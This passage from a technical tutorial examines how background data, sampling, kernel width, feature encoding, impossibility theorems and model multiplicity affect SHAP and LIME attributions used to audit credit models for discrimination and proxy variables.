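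A sample of 100 rows can easily miss a small group. If 1 per cent of people have a certain value, the chance that none of 100 random rows contains it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The chance falls to 13 per cent with 200 rows and to just under 5 per cent with 300.

An auditor may miss a rule about a rare group if none of the explained applicants belong to it. Suppose the model adds 0.50 to the score of anyone with a particular nationality, which 1 per cent of applicants have. For those applicants, nationality gets an attribution of 0.495 if the background data is representative and 0.50 if it leaves the group out, so the auditor would notice it either way. For everyone else, the attribution is −0.005 with the representative background and 0 without the group, and both are easy to overlook. A larger background barely helps here, so the auditor needs to explain some applicants who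 have the rare nationality.

For common values, the main problem is noise in the background average. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the average age of 100 random rows is typically off by 1.5 years, which changes age's attribution by 0.015 in the linear example. With 1,000 rows, the typical attribution error is about 0.005. An error of 0.015 is harmless when the top two features have attributions of 0.30 and 0.10, but it can reorder features whose attributions are close.

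Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how much attributions vary between background samples, using a neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from 21 variables. For each background size, they drew 100 random samples and used each to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients. Increasing the size from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of age's attribution, summed over patients, from 153 to 11, and that of heart rate's from 27 to 5.

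They also ranked the variables by total absolute attribution over all patients, which should even out much of the noise in individual explanations, but the rankings still changed between background samples. Pairs of rankings averaged 0.43 with 100 background rows and 0.64 with 1,000, on a score of exact agreement in order where 1 means identical. The variables at the top and bottom kept their places better than those in the middle, where an auditor might well find a protected attribute with a moderate effect. Yuan and colleagues advise using as many rows as computing time allows, since that time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Their evidence comes from one data set and one model.

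Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested more data sets and models with 100 background rows, a common size. They explained each person's prediction five times, changing the background rows but not the model. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data set, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs of runs. The same kind of network gave much steadier results on two smaller data sets, where the most frequent top feature ranked first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. For one credit refusal that the model made with high confidence, the top three features were loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

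The attributions themselves had moved very little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the overall distance between pairs of explanations, almost none exceeded their threshold for disagreement. The rankings changed because several features had similar attributions, so an auditor who relies on ranks has to test whether the ranks are stable.

Selecting background rows to resemble the full data set helps only partly. One method that does this reduced the disagreement over the top feature from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent. The SHAP documentation suggests summarising a large background by k-means clustering, which replaces many rows with a few typical ones. Hwang and colleagues found that this made reruns agree much better with each other, but the results often differed from those given by the full background. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features under k-means differed from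 the full-background result by more than the study's threshold in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for randomly chosen rows.

### Sampling coalitions

KernelSHAP has a second source of error when it runs its regression on a sample of coalitions, and a larger background does not reduce it. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, points out that if each feature adds the same amount to every coalition, KernelSHAP recovers the Shapley values exactly from any sample with enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. With such a sample, coalition sampling causes error only when features interact, so all the error in a linear model's attributions comes from the background rows.

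By default, SHAP's KernelExplainer evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, which covers every coalition for up to 11 features. With 20 features, it covers 2,088 out of just over a million, or 0.2 per cent. Each coalition needs an average over the background data, so 100 background rows mean about 209,000 model runs per applicant. The credit data in Hwang and colleagues' study had ten features, and they allowed 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover them all. The choice of background rows therefore probably explains most of the disagreement in that study, though they caution that their design does not fully separate its effect from that of coalition sampling.

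A bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on selecting text for language models, shows how the errors combine. It applies to the method that averages over $M$ random orders of the $d$ features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every attribution satisfies

$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{M}} + 2\varepsilon$$

Here $B$ is the most that any feature can change a coalition's value, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any coalition's value. In an audit, $\varepsilon$ can represent the error from using a limited number of background rows. For 20 features, $B = 0.2$ and 95 per cent confidence, the first term is 0.023 with 1,000 orders and half that with 4,000. If the background sample makes $\varepsilon$ 0.02, the second term is 0.04 however many orders the auditor adds.

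*Adalina* (2026) shows how many coalition values guarantee a chosen accuracy for KernelSHAP. For a model with 20 features and outputs between 0 and 1, roughly 200,000 values guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the combined error of all the attributions is below 0.1. That is about a hundred times the library's default. Real models usually need far fewer values, because the guarantee covers the worst case, but an auditor who keeps the default cannot cite it as evidence that the error is small.

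Leverage SHAP, an estimator that Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, samples every coalition size with equal probability, whereas the usual sampling follows KernelSHAP's weights (*PolySHAP*, 2026). With ten features, the usual sampling picks a single-feature coalition almost three times as often as a coalition of five. Theoretical results differ on how much this change helps. The bounds in *Adalina* grow at the same rate for both estimators. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that a sample of order $d\log^2 d$ is enough for the main term of the error to outweigh the remainder with Leverage SHAP, compared with order $d\log^4 d$ for KernelSHAP. An analyst needs to know when the main term dominates before basing error bars on it.

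Another KernelExplainer default, introduced in version 0.47.0 in March 2025, keeps only ten features in the regression. In a model with 30 features, at least 20 then get an attribution of zero, just as features outside the top $K$ do in LIME. An auditor should switch this selection off, because a protected attribute ranked eleventh would look as though the model didn't use it.

### LIME's kernel width, sample and seed

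The basic version of LIME with switches uses no background data, but Bordt and colleagues note that its explanations depend on the kernel width and the number of altered versions. Citing a theoretical analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), they describe LIME as reflecting the gradient of the model's output at the chosen case. A gradient is a local slope, and a wider kernel averages the slope over a larger region.

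Two small examples from earlier show the effect: the credit game, and the sickness score of 0 with neither symptom, 5 with one and 2 with both. Suppose LIME samples all four combinations equally often, and the squared distance from the original is the number of switches that are off. For two features, the coefficient has a simple form. If $a = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$ is the weight that remains after turning off one switch, then

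$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{on}} + a\,\Delta_{\text{off}}}{1 + a}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ is what the feature adds when the other feature is present and $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is what it adds when the other is absent.

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Income in the credit game | Either symptom in the sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | −0.85 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
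| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Very wide | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Income's coefficient hardly changes, but each symptom's coefficient changes sign. At a width of 1.4, LIME gives both symptoms a coefficient of zero, although adding one symptom can raise the score by 5 or lower it by 3. Drawing more altered versions would not reveal the problem, because zero is the correct solution to the regression at that width.

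The number of altered versions and the random seed affect how close LIME comes to that answer. At a width of 1.2 with 50 altered versions, each symptom's coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across seeds, so roughly a quarter of runs would give it the wrong sign. With 5,000 versions, the standard deviation is about 0.05. Coefficients are steadier for features that interact less, and the standard deviation for income with 50 versions is only 0.013.

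With many features, LIME may also select different ones on different runs. An auditor can check this by repeating the explanation. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier stability measures for LIME that compare the selected features and their coefficients across repetitions. Agreement between runs at one kernel width doesn't show what happens at another, so the auditor has to vary the width as well as the seed.

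### How the columns are coded

Attributions also depend on how features are encoded. In an earlier paper from the same group, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues tested this on ACS Income, a set of census records for 46,144 people in Virginia. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained an XGBoost model, a type of tree ensemble, with exact ages, then grouped ages into bins and trained a new model for each grouping. The explainer used the same encoding as the model each time.

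Age became less important when it was grouped into fewer bins. Its rank changed by up to 20 places for some people, and where it had ranked first with exact ages, it often fell three to five places. The data had only eight original features, but a change of 20 places was possible because the models used one-hot encoding, which gives each category, such as one occupation, its own yes-or-no column.

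Merging race categories had a similar effect. The baseline had four categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. Hwang and colleagues then kept one category and merged the rest, again training a new model. Race's average attribution fell in every version. With the categories White and non-White, the average fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race was the most important feature fell sharply. With Asian and non-Asian, race was the most important feature for fewer people, but its average attribution for those people was higher than in the baseline.

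Some of these changes in attributions reflect real changes in the models. A model that receives only "under 50" or "50 and over" cannot distinguish a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old, so it may depend less on age. Retraining with the same encoding can also change attributions. On small data sets in the 2026 rerun study, training with a new random seed generally changed explanations more than drawing new background rows did, but on ACS Income it changed them less. The encoding results therefore show that an auditor cannot assume a feature's rank in one version of a model will hold in the next, but they are weaker evidence about errors in SHAP itself.

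One-hot encoding can also make race look less important than it is, even when the model stays the same. An explanation may split the effect of race between columns such as "White: yes" and "Black: no", so that neither ranks high. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of all the columns that came from one original feature before ranking it. An auditor should do the same and report the encoding.

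### Other explainers and other models

Attributions also depend on the choice of method, even when the data and encoding are fixed. Bordt and colleagues applied four explainers to one prediction by a tree ensemble trained on 12 features to predict income. Two were versions of SHAP with different value functions, the third was LIME, and the fourth was DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would reverse the decision. The four gave markedly different attributions. For instance, SHAP for trees gave a large share to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different aspects of the model, but they worry that whoever supplies the explanation can choose among them. This matters most when the supplier and the recipient have opposing interests.

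Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Bordt and colleagues also kept the method fixed and changed the model. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions and had similar accuracy, at 71 and 74 per cent. SHAP gave them different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. The two models may still differ on the composite inputs, so this need not be a fault in SHAP. The result still means that an auditor cannot explain a lender's model by training a substitute that makes nearly the same decisions.

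Their last comparison shows a more serious problem. They trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on randomly assigned ones. The first was right for 96 per cent of test cases and the second for 36 per cent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Plausible-looking attributions are therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about its subject.

### What to fix in advance and report

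Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and propose that every study report the ones it made. An auditor has a further reason to write them down before seeing any attributions, because so many settings are reasonable that either side could otherwise keep trying different ones until it got the result it wanted.

Some settings are easy to overlook. SHAP's TreeExplainer uses the marginal method if the analyst supplies background data; otherwise, it follows the training counts in the tree. For XGBoost classifiers, it explains log-odds by default instead of probabilities. An attribution of 1 in log-odds can mean a rise in predicted probability from 50 to 73 per cent, or from 95 to 98 per cent.

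| Setting | What the auditor should record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and whether the attributions explain a probability, log-odds or a decision |
| Method | Explainer, software version and value function |
| Background data | Which population, how many rows, which rows, and how many have each value of the protected attribute |
| Coalitions | Number evaluated, sampling method, and any limit on the number of features |
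| LIME | Kernel width, number of altered versions, number of features kept, and fit of the linear model |
| Encoding | Bins, merged categories, and whether ranks use the sum of one-hot columns |
| People explained | How the auditor chose them, including any with rare values |
| Repetition | Number of runs and all random seeds |
| Criterion | The attribution or rank at which a feature counts as suspect |

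The auditor can obtain error bars by repeating each explanation with new background rows and coalitions, then reporting the average and spread of every attribution. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting such a distribution instead of a single run, with measures that take ranks into account. A useful figure for an audit is the share of runs in which the suspect feature ranks in the top three.

The number of runs limits what the auditor can infer from that share. If race never reaches the top three in five independent runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on how often it would do so is still 45 per cent. With 20 runs, the number that *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) used to test KernelSHAP's stability, the limit is 14 per cent. But one pass over 9,000 people in the ten-feature credit data took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so an auditor may have to explain fewer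 people to explain each one more often.

Error bars from reruns cover only random variation. Changing the comparison group, the encoding or LIME's kernel width changes what the runs estimate, so the new result can lie far outside the old error bars. For these settings, the auditor should choose at least one reasonable alternative in advance, repeat the main analysis with it, and report both results.

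## Does an attribution show whether the model responds to a feature?

Fixed settings and error bars make an attribution repeatable, but it may still not show how the model's output would change if the feature changed. For example, suppose a model has only one feature, with background values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the auditor explains a case where the feature's value is 0. The attribution is then the output for this case minus the average output over the background values.

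The model $f(x) = x$ returns 0 for this case and averages 0 over the background, so the feature gets an attribution of 0, although any change in the feature changes the output by the same amount. A second model, $g$, returns 0 when the feature is within 0.3 of zero and 1 otherwise. Since 70 per cent of the background lies outside that range, $g$ averages 0.7 and the attribution is −0.7, although moving the feature by 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction doesn't change the output. An auditor who read the size of the attribution as the strength of the model's response near this case would be wrong about both models, even though both attributions are exact.

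### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the background. This is the efficiency axiom under another name.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

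SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

The theorem treats the auditor's question as a statistical test. The auditor looks at the attributions for one case and reports either that the model responds to the feature near that case or that it doesn't. Sensitivity is the probability that the test reports a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model in the class on which the test does worst. An auditor who ignored the attributions and reported a response with probability $q$ would have a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee more than that:

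$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The result needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include models that behave one way near the case and another way further off. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and neural networks can easily represent them. Second, some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about.

Adding two more models to the example gives the core of the proof.

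| Output within 0.3 of the origin | Output elsewhere | Responds near 0? | Attribution at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | Yes | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| $x$ | 1 | Yes | −0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | No | −0.7 |

Each attribution value occurs in one model that responds to the feature and one that doesn't. Suppose a test reports a response with probability $q$ whenever the attribution is −0.7. The third model limits its sensitivity to at most $q$, and the fourth limits its specificity to at most $1-q$, so the two cannot sum to more than 1.

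The same argument works for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, because one can always choose outputs further away that shift the average by the required amount. With several features, one can build a model as a sum of single-feature functions. Linearity then lets one set each feature's attribution separately, and completeness fixes its value. The argument also holds if a steep straight slope replaces each sudden jump in the table.

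The mismatch between attribution and response can also occur without extreme outputs. For example, one score could be 0.5 for everyone, while another equals $0.5 + x$ within 0.3 of the origin and 0.5 elsewhere. Both stay between 0.2 and 0.8, and both give the feature an attribution of 0 at the origin, though only the second responds to the feature.

### Tests on trained models

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not that training often produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on trained neural networks to test how well attributions can be used for two tasks. The first was predicting whether changing a feature would move the output in the direction a person wants (recourse), and the second was detecting whether the output depends on a feature that should make no difference (a spurious feature). For each method they drew an ROC curve, which plots the share of real responses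 detected against the false alarm rate as the threshold for reporting a response varies. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

Gradients and LIME, which are simpler methods, did better than SHAP in some of these comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover them, because neither is complete. In the credit game, for instance, LIME's coefficients summed to 0.57 instead of 0.50. Both also concentrate on inputs near the case, which suits questions about small changes. But they can also be wrong. For example, the gradient of $g$ at the origin is 0, which is correct for a change of 0.2 but wrong for a change of 0.5.

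A more recent test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), applied SHAP to components of a language model found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler parts. It compared the attributions with the results of ablation, which means switching a component off and measuring how the output changes. Across 100 sentences, attributions computed for each sentence predicted the direction of the change better than attributions averaged over many sentences. They also seemed better at ranking components by the size of their effect, but this advantage came from showing which components were active in the sentence, and it disappeared when the comparison included only those components.

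*VARSHAP* (2025) accepts the criticism that SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from the case, and proposes a local attribution based on how much the output varies. Within 0.3 of the origin, the output of $f(x) = x$ varies and the output of $g$ doesn't, so such a measure separates them. But the variance would be the same for $f(x) = -x$, so an auditor who wants to know whether a feature counts for or against an applicant would need something more.

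### Asking the model directly

An auditor who can query the model may not need an attribution to answer a local question. In the one-feature example, a single query at 0.1 distinguishes the two models, since $f$ returns 0.1 and $g$ returns 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it.

The cost rises when a response may appear only for particular combinations of values. Suppose the auditor draws random inputs from a region around the case, and the output changes by more than a chosen threshold in a share $p$ of that region. The chance that all $n$ queries miss the response is $(1-p)^n$. To find it with probability $s$, it is enough to make

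$$n \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-s}$$

queries. If the response fills 1 per cent of the region, 230 queries find it nine times out of ten. If it fills only a ten-thousandth, the auditor needs about 23,000 queries for the same chance, which is still far fewer than the 209,000 model runs in the earlier KernelSHAP example. Direct queries also raise no false alarms if the model is deterministic, because every response the auditor reports is one the model has actually given.

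The auditor doesn't know $p$ in advance, but a limit on how fast the output can change gives a minimum value for it. If the output is very different at one point, it must also be somewhat different throughout a small block around that point. But if the response peaks in a corner of the region and the auditor is varying $k$ features, only $1/2^k$ of that block lies inside the region. This multiplies the number of queries by 16 for four features and by about 1,000 for ten. Checking one named feature by direct querying therefore takes few queries, but finding an unknown combination can take a great many.

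### Questions the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers a worst case, a local question and a single explanation. Change any of these and attributions can be much more informative.

If the auditor knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, because the class of linear models is not rich enough. The auditor can then calculate a feature's weight exactly by dividing its marginal attribution by the difference between the person's value and the background average. This fails only when the person's value equals the average, which is why $f(x) = x$ got 0 at the origin, and any other value of $x$ would have revealed the weight.

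Even for a linear model, a correct attribution describes the model, not the outcome it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, SHAP and LIME all give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model remove noise from other features. Suppose one column records people's weight with their clothes on and another the weight of the clothes. A model that predicts illness from body weight can subtract the second column from the first. The weight of the clothes then gets an attribution, although it has nothing to do with illness. That is the right answer for an auditor asking what the model uses, but it doesn't mean that heavy clothes are a sign of illness.

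Features with only two values are also easier. If a model adds up separate effects of its features, and a share $r$ of the background has the value 1, then a person with the value 1 gets an attribution of

$$\phi = (1-r)\,\bigl(f(1) - f(0)\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the part of the model that depends on this feature. Unless everyone in the background has the value 1, the attribution is zero only if switching the feature makes no difference. There are no distant values that could shift the average, as there were for $g$. This matters for audits because lenders often code protected attributes such as sex in this way.

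Explaining many people helps with features that have more values. In the one-feature example, $f$ gives attributions of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 to people at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, while $g$ gives −0.7 to everyone near the origin and 0.3 to everyone else. Plotting the attributions against the feature's values recovers each model's shape. This works for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, as long as the explained people cover the values the auditor cares about.

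Neither of these results holds when features interact. If the earlier sickness score were 0 instead of 2 for a patient with both symptoms, each symptom's attribution would be 0, even though removing either one would raise the score to 5.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples in which exactly computed SHAP scores mislead. One of its criteria for judging the scores is whether a feature belongs to a smallest set of features that can be changed to alter the output. One example is a regression model. The paper also cites work arguing that the same flaws can occur in infinitely differentiable models, so an auditor could not rule them out by knowing that a model is smooth.

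A nonzero attribution is safer to interpret than a zero. The null player axiom assigns zero to any feature the model ignores, so a nonzero exact marginal Shapley value shows that the model uses the feature somewhere. The feature may still make no difference to the model's output for inputs close to those of the applicant being explained.

### The reply that SHAP makes a comparison

Some researchers defend Shapley values by arguing that they were never meant to measure a response to small changes. Even the critical paper *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* offers a sympathetic reading, in which Shapley values answer the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" On this reading, the −0.7 for $g$ is correct, because the case scores 0.7 below average and its only feature accounts for the whole difference.

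The same paper points out a weakness in this reading. There may be no case whose output equals the average, so nobody would have expected that output. Model $g$, for example, returns only 0 or 1, never 0.7. A rejected applicant also usually wants a comparison with people who were accepted, not with an average of accepted and rejected applicants.

Two papers from 2021, before the theorem, proposed choosing the comparison more carefully. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* uses counterfactuals as the background, meaning cases similar to the applicant that got the other decision. It aims to explain why the lender rejected this applicant and accepted similar ones. *Rational Shapley Values* draws the background from the data relevant to the person asking, such as someone who wants to know why she got an average credit score instead of a better one. It defends Shapley values as an efficient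 summary of a large set of counterfactuals, which would be hard to take in one by one.

The theorem assumes that some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood, so it does not apply if the auditor draws the whole background from inside it. Suppose the auditor of the one-feature models compares the case with cases slightly above it, using a background drawn evenly from between 0 and 0.3. Model $f$ averages 0.15 over this background, so the feature's attribution is −0.15 for $f$. For $g$ it is 0. Both attributions correctly describe how the models respond to the feature near the case.

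The direction of the comparison matters as much as its narrowness. A background spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 would give both models an attribution of 0, since the values of $f$ on either side of the origin cancel. An attribution is still an average over the comparison group, so it can hide a response that raises the output relative to some members and lowers it relative to others. The defence works for an auditor who can say in advance which comparison matters, but it doesn't justify reading SHAP's default output as a measure of response.

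### Rankings that differ between equally good models

Lenders retrain their models, and an auditor may want to know whether a finding about one version will hold for the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study this question for correlated features. They rank features by overall importance, for example by the average size of their SHAP attributions over many cases, and define three desirable properties of a ranking:

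- Faithful: if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: for every two features, the ranking puts one above the other. This is a different property from completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

The theorem assumes a condition called the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, the first has the larger attribution in one model and the second has the larger attribution in another. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. Suppose a ranking had all three and put income above debt ratio. Because it is stable, it would also put income first for a model in which debt ratio has the larger attribution, so it would not be faithful to that model.

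Caraker and colleagues checked the proof, along with 304 other theorems and lemmas, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Others depend on some or all of 16 axioms, which include a simplified account of how boosted trees divide their splits among correlated features. The Lean check shows that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but it doesn't show that real trees obey them. At a correlation of 0.9, the axioms imply that the dominant feature in a group gets 5.26 times as many splits as the others. The measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3, so Caraker and colleagues treat ratios derived from the axioms as rough predictions.

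They also describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties.

The proof is short and relies mostly on the Rashomon property, which correlation alone does not guarantee. The two features must also be about equally useful to the model. In 50 tree ensembles trained on breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in the ranking at a rate of 48 per cent, close to chance. For another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, the rate was 2 per cent. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, no correlated pair was unstable, including age and length of credit history, which had a correlation of 0.86.

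Unstable pairs are still common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets, and in 52 of the data sets at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10 per cent. They also simulated a lender with several correlated income features. For 43 per cent of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

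Some of the instability measured in the breast cancer study came from giving each model its own split of the data into training and test cases. When every model shared the same split, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. Sampling error in SHAP explains little of the rest. Explaining one neural network 20 times with different background samples of 50 rows made 47 pairs unstable, while training 20 different networks made 380 unstable. *Signal or noise?* independently found instability in networks that classify heart recordings. Attributions from networks that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.52, although all the networks performed well.

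The attributions for any one model may still be correct. Hwang and colleagues note that Shapley values are unique once the model, the input and the value function are fixed. If one version of a lender's model relies on income and the next relies on debt ratio, their attributions should differ.

Caraker and colleagues call a SHAP audit of two such features a coin flip, but they acknowledge that their theorem is about the set of models that training might produce, not one deployed model. Two auditors who examine the same model with the same settings will get the same ranking, but that ranking could change if the owner retrained the model.

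Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. Features that are nearly equal need more models than that. For the two measures of tumour size, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate only from 45 to 30 per cent. The average also describes the training procedure instead of the model that made the decisions, and an outside auditor without the training data cannot compute it. Caraker and colleagues also suggest reporting the total attribution of a correlated group, which is more stable than the attributions of its members. An auditor can do this for a single deployed model, and can also report the individual attributions with a warning that their order may change at the next retraining.

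## Can attributions reveal reliance on a proxy for a protected trait?

A lender can delete the race column and still treat people differently by race, because postcodes, surnames and occupations are correlated with it. The marginal Shapley value of race is then correctly zero, since race is not an input to the model. To find the proxy, an auditor has to look at the other columns or use a method that links them to race.

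### Direct use, proxies and explained gaps

Approval rates can differ between two groups because the model uses group membership, a permitted feature that serves as a proxy for it, or something that the decision-maker has good reason to consider and that is more common in one group. Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a moving company that screens job applicants in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Men are on average better at lifting heavy weights, so a system that uses only lifting ability will hire fewer women. The company could defend that system as a business necessity, but not one that used applicants' sex.

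US law has separate frameworks for these cases, as Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. Disparate treatment is the intentional and direct use of a protected attribute for a prohibited purpose. Disparate impact starts from a significant difference in outcomes, whatever its cause, but further argument must trace that difference to a feature whose use is not excused by business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, for example, the employer required a high-school diploma that had little to do with the jobs. EU insurance rules on sex are broader and forbid insurers to base prices on it either directly or indirectly (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2023, *Insurance Pricing*).

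### A proxy in two postcodes

Suppose a model approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2. Groups A and B are equal in size, and 80 per cent of group A but only 20 per cent of group B live in postcode 1. The approval rates are therefore 80 and 20 per cent, a gap of 60 points. The table shows the attributions for the approval of a group A member in postcode 1, with group membership included as a feature alongside postcode even though the model ignores it.

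| What is known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group A only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Postcode 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of group | 0 | 0.15 |
| Attribution of postcode | 0.5 | 0.35 |

An auditor who looked only at the marginal attribution of group would see no sign of the 60-point gap. Its conditional attribution is 0.15 for every member of group A and −0.15 for every member of group B. This difference of 0.30 accounts for half of the gap, and the attributions of postcode account for the other half.

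If we relabel the table so that A is men, B is women, and "postcode 1" is "can lift 25 kilograms", every number stays the same. But the model, which looked like redlining before, is now one that a moving company might well defend. We can't use either kind of Shapley value to distinguish a proxy from a legitimate feature that differs between groups, because the difference depends on what the column means and why it predicts the outcome.

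### Tracing a gap back to its features

Attributions can still help an auditor find which features produce a gap between groups. Datta, Sen and Zick designed Quantitative Input Influence (2016) to explain any quantity the auditor chooses, including the difference between two groups' approval rates.

1. Measure the gap with the applicants' real data.
2. Give every applicant a random value for one feature, drawn from the data without regard to their other features.
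3. Run the model again and measure the new gap. The change is the influence of that feature.
4. Do the same for sets of features, because randomising one column may have no effect while another can take its place. Then average what each feature adds to the sets, using the Shapley formula.

In the postcode example, randomising group leaves the gap at 60 points. Randomising postcode gives both groups an approval rate of 50 per cent and closes the gap, so the method assigns all 60 points to postcode.

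Datta, Sen and Zick tested this on income classifiers trained on US census data. In a logistic regression, removing sex as an input cut its influence on the outcome from 0.036 to zero, but the correlation between sex and the predicted outcome barely changed, from 0.218 to 0.215. In another classifier that included sex as an input, randomising marital status reduced the gap between the sexes by 0.09, while randomising sex reduced it by 0.07.

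Randomising relationship status, a closely related column, increased the gap by 0.09. Similarly, in a classifier that predicted arrests, drug history was correlated with race, but using it narrowed the gap between racial groups. An auditor who removed every feature correlated with race could therefore make outcomes more unequal.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, split the gap itself into Shapley values. They define a game whose total is the difference between the groups' average outputs. Because Shapley values are additive, each feature's share comes to the difference between its average attributions in the two groups:

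$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid B]$$

An auditor who already has marginal attributions and knows who belongs to which group can calculate each feature's share of the gap between groups without running the model again. In the postcode example, the average marginal attribution of postcode is 0.30 in group A and −0.30 in group B, so postcode gets the whole 0.60 gap and group gets nothing. With conditional values, which Begley and colleagues also allow, each gets 0.30.

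Begley and colleagues compared an income model with a retrained version that no longer responded to sex. The two made the same prediction for more than 98 per cent of test cases. Sex's share of the gap in average output between men and women fell to zero, but the shares of marital status and relationship status rose, and the gap only shrank from 0.193 to 0.184. They point out that nobody can lower the sum of the shares without narrowing the gap. That guarantee is useful, but an auditor can get the sum without Shapley values, by comparing average outputs. Shapley values add the split between features, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

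The split can also show proxies that are not visible in the total. When Begley and colleagues corrected the model to bring the gap close to zero, marital status still widened the gap between the sexes, while sex and relationship status narrowed it by almost the same amount.

### Predicting the group from the attributions

Comparing averages misses differences between groups that don't change the averages. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether a classifier can predict a person's group from their attributions.

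1. Compute Shapley values for people the audited model was not trained on, leaving out any attribution for the protected attribute itself.
2. Train a second model, the inspector, to predict group membership from these values.
3. Test the inspector on new people by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.
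4. If the AUC is significantly different from 0.5, examine the inspector to see which attributions it relies on.

In the postcode example, the marginal attribution of postcode is 0.5 for people in postcode 1 and −0.5 for everyone else. An inspector that predicts group A when this attribution is positive has an AUC of 0.80, even without access to an attribution for group.

The sum of a person's attributions determines the model's output, so if the attributions carry no information about the person's group, neither does the output. But the output can carry no information about the group even when the attributions do. Suppose a score is the sum of two features, and group A tends to do well on the first and badly on the second, while group B does the reverse. The two groups can have the same distribution of scores. Comparing outcomes would then show no difference between them, but inspecting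 the attributions would show that their scores tend to come from different features.

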